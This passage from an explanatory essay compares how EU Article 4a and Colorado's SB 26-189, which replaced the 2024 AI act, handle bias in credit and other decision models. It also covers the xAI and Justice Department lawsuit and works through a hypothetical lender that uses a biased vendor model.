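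Companies can already use the permission in Article 4a, without waiting until December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to prepare.

The privacy objection is that a company with a list of its customers' ethnic origins could misuse it, lose it or find new purposes for it. Dutch parents have particular reason to worry because their tax authority treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor for fraud. In a January 2026 joint opinion, which the National Law Review summarizes, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope, strong safeguards and a test of strict necessity. The final text keeps that test and justifies the exception by calling correcting bias a "substantial public interest".

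The conditions answer much of the objection, but they also make the permission harder to use. A lender may know its customers' ethnic origins while its vendor has the model, and the ban on sharing appears to stop the lender from sending the vendor those records. The vendor could instead write the test, and the lender could run it and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. The deletion rule makes later checks harder, because a corrected model can become biased again on new applicants, as Amsterdam's may have done, and a company that has deleted its data will have to collect more to find out.

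Article 4a also doesn't supply the data. A lender that asks applicants about their ethnic origin may get few answers from people who distrust lenders, which would make the test least reliable for them. The article permits deployers to look for bias but states that it doesn't oblige them to, so a lender that would rather not know doesn't have to check.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

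Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a familiar idea in US law, roughly means what a sensible company would do in the same circumstances. The act also required annual impact assessments, risk management programs, and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A vendor that had trained a model on old loan decisions without checking them would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

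Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that businesses objected to the cost and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. After long negotiations with groups that wanted more consumer protection, the legislature passed SB 26-189, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30. Its replacement applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old act in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

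The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Its remaining requirements are mostly disclosures, which apply when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a loan, job, home or public benefit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies this term to output that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects its outcome.

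A developer must tell each deployer what the system is for, what kinds of data it learned from (as far as the developer knows), what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. The developer must also give notice of important updates. That notice would help a lender whose vendor changes the language model behind its product.

A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to get more information, including the developer's name and the sources of the person's data. Worse prices or terms can count as a decision against someone if they seriously limit that person's access to the service, so Colorado's law may cover some pricing models that the EU's does not. The person can also ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider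 the decision. The deployer has to offer this review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have the authority to change the result and must not simply accept the software's answer.

None of these provisions requires anyone to examine data for bias. Developers must disclose known limitations, so a developer that never tests for a gap between groups would not have to report one. Hospitals and other organizations under the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the disclosure rules, so those rules probably would not cover the care-management algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness.

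Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a problem if a fix is possible, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an additional 40% of a full-time position. This is much less supervision than what led US banks to set up fair-lending teams.

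### How Colorado divides the blame

The new law also applies to lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. Both developers and deployers can be liable when their software influences an unlawful decision, and courts must divide fault between them according to how much each contributed. In California, Mobley had to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers, whereas a plaintiff in Colorado can cite a statute that names developers. The statute leaves some doubt, though, about whether it extends liability to any developer the older laws did not already cover.

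A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Suppose a vendor sells a model for choosing which customers to send advertisements to, and a lender uses it to refuse loans. Only the lender would be liable for the refusals if the vendor had done nothing to promote or support that use.

The law also voids indemnity clauses that would make a developer cover a deployer's liability for the deployer's own part in discrimination, or the reverse. A large vendor therefore can't make a small lender pay for the vendor's mistakes, so the vendor still has a reason to test its model. Both companies may still buy insurance, and a developer that supplied the required documents may have a deployer cover its liability for uses the developer never intended.

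This part of the law may do more against inherited bias than the disclosures. A court could treat a failure to test as fault, which would give developers a reason to look for disparities even though the rest of the statute doesn't require it. But a plaintiff first has to show that a decision broke existing law, and SB 26-189 does not define discrimination or settle whether an unintended disparity in consumer credit would qualify.

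### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Weiser over the 2024 act on April 9, 2026, before Colorado replaced it. The company made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI regards developing a model as a form of expression, so it sees a duty to prevent discriminatory output as a restriction on speech.

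The federal government moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

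Colorado's stated purpose was to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A defender of the act could add that a company can often narrow a gap without treating anyone differently by race. For example, a hospital that predicts illness instead of cost applies one rule to all its patients. The federal objection to the exemption is harder to answer, because the exemption could have allowed a lender to favor one group openly. The free-speech claim seems to fit a chatbot's essays better than a score that leads a lender to refuse a loan, since lenders have long had to obey discrimination law when they choose borrowers.

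No court has heard these arguments. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved that agreement and let the federal government join the suit, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still pending on October 8. The replacement law contains neither the duty to prevent disparities nor the exemption, so little of what the federal government objected to remains. xAI could still object that the required disclosures compel speech.

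Businesses now mainly want more time. Weiser's department published draft rules on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding. The promise also suggests that the department will at first pay little attention to inherited bias, which is seldom intentional. As of November 20, the law was still due to start on January 1, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

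### One lender under both laws

Suppose a vendor trains a credit model on the invented lender's old file, in which loan officers had unjustly refused 75 applicants from group B. A second lender buys the model and uses it to approve or refuse personal loans.

| Task | EU, from December 2, 2027 | Colorado, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the old loan decisions for bias | Vendor | No specific duty |
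| Take measures against the bias | Vendor | No specific duty |
| Tell the lender how to use the model | Vendor | Vendor |
| Check the data that go into the finished model | Lender, where it controls them | No specific duty |
| Tell applicants about the model | Lender | Lender |

In the EU, the vendor would have to address its assumption that an officer's approval indicates a creditworthy applicant. Examining that assumption seriously would mean asking how the officers decided. If A and B are ethnic groups, Article 4a would let the vendor use data on applicants' ethnicity, provided it could get any, and it would find approval rates of 60% and 30%. It could then train the model on repayment instead of approval, or reweigh the records. Public bodies that enforce equality law could also obtain the vendor's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, which would help an applicant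 who sees only their own refusal.

This assumes the vendor first sells the model on or after December 2, 2027. If it first sells the model before then, neither company has these duties until the design changes significantly.

In Colorado, the vendor would list past loan decisions among its training data, and an alert lender might ask who had made them. Suppose nobody asks, and the model wrongly refuses 75 new applicants from B. The right to correct wrong data does not help them, because their own data are accurate and the errors are in the labels of earlier applicants. If 15 of the 75 request a human review and 10 succeed, the other 65 still have no loan and the model stays the same.

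Suppose some of the 65 sue, and a court finds that the refusals broke state law, sets damages at $100,000, and assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor for not testing the model and 30% to the lender for not asking about it. The vendor would owe $70,000 and the lender $30,000, whatever their contract said about indemnity. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the applicants might collect only the lender's $30,000, because SB 26-189 does not itself make either company pay the other's share. A solvent vendor would have a good reason to retrain the model after such a judgment, but SB 26-189 would not require it to.
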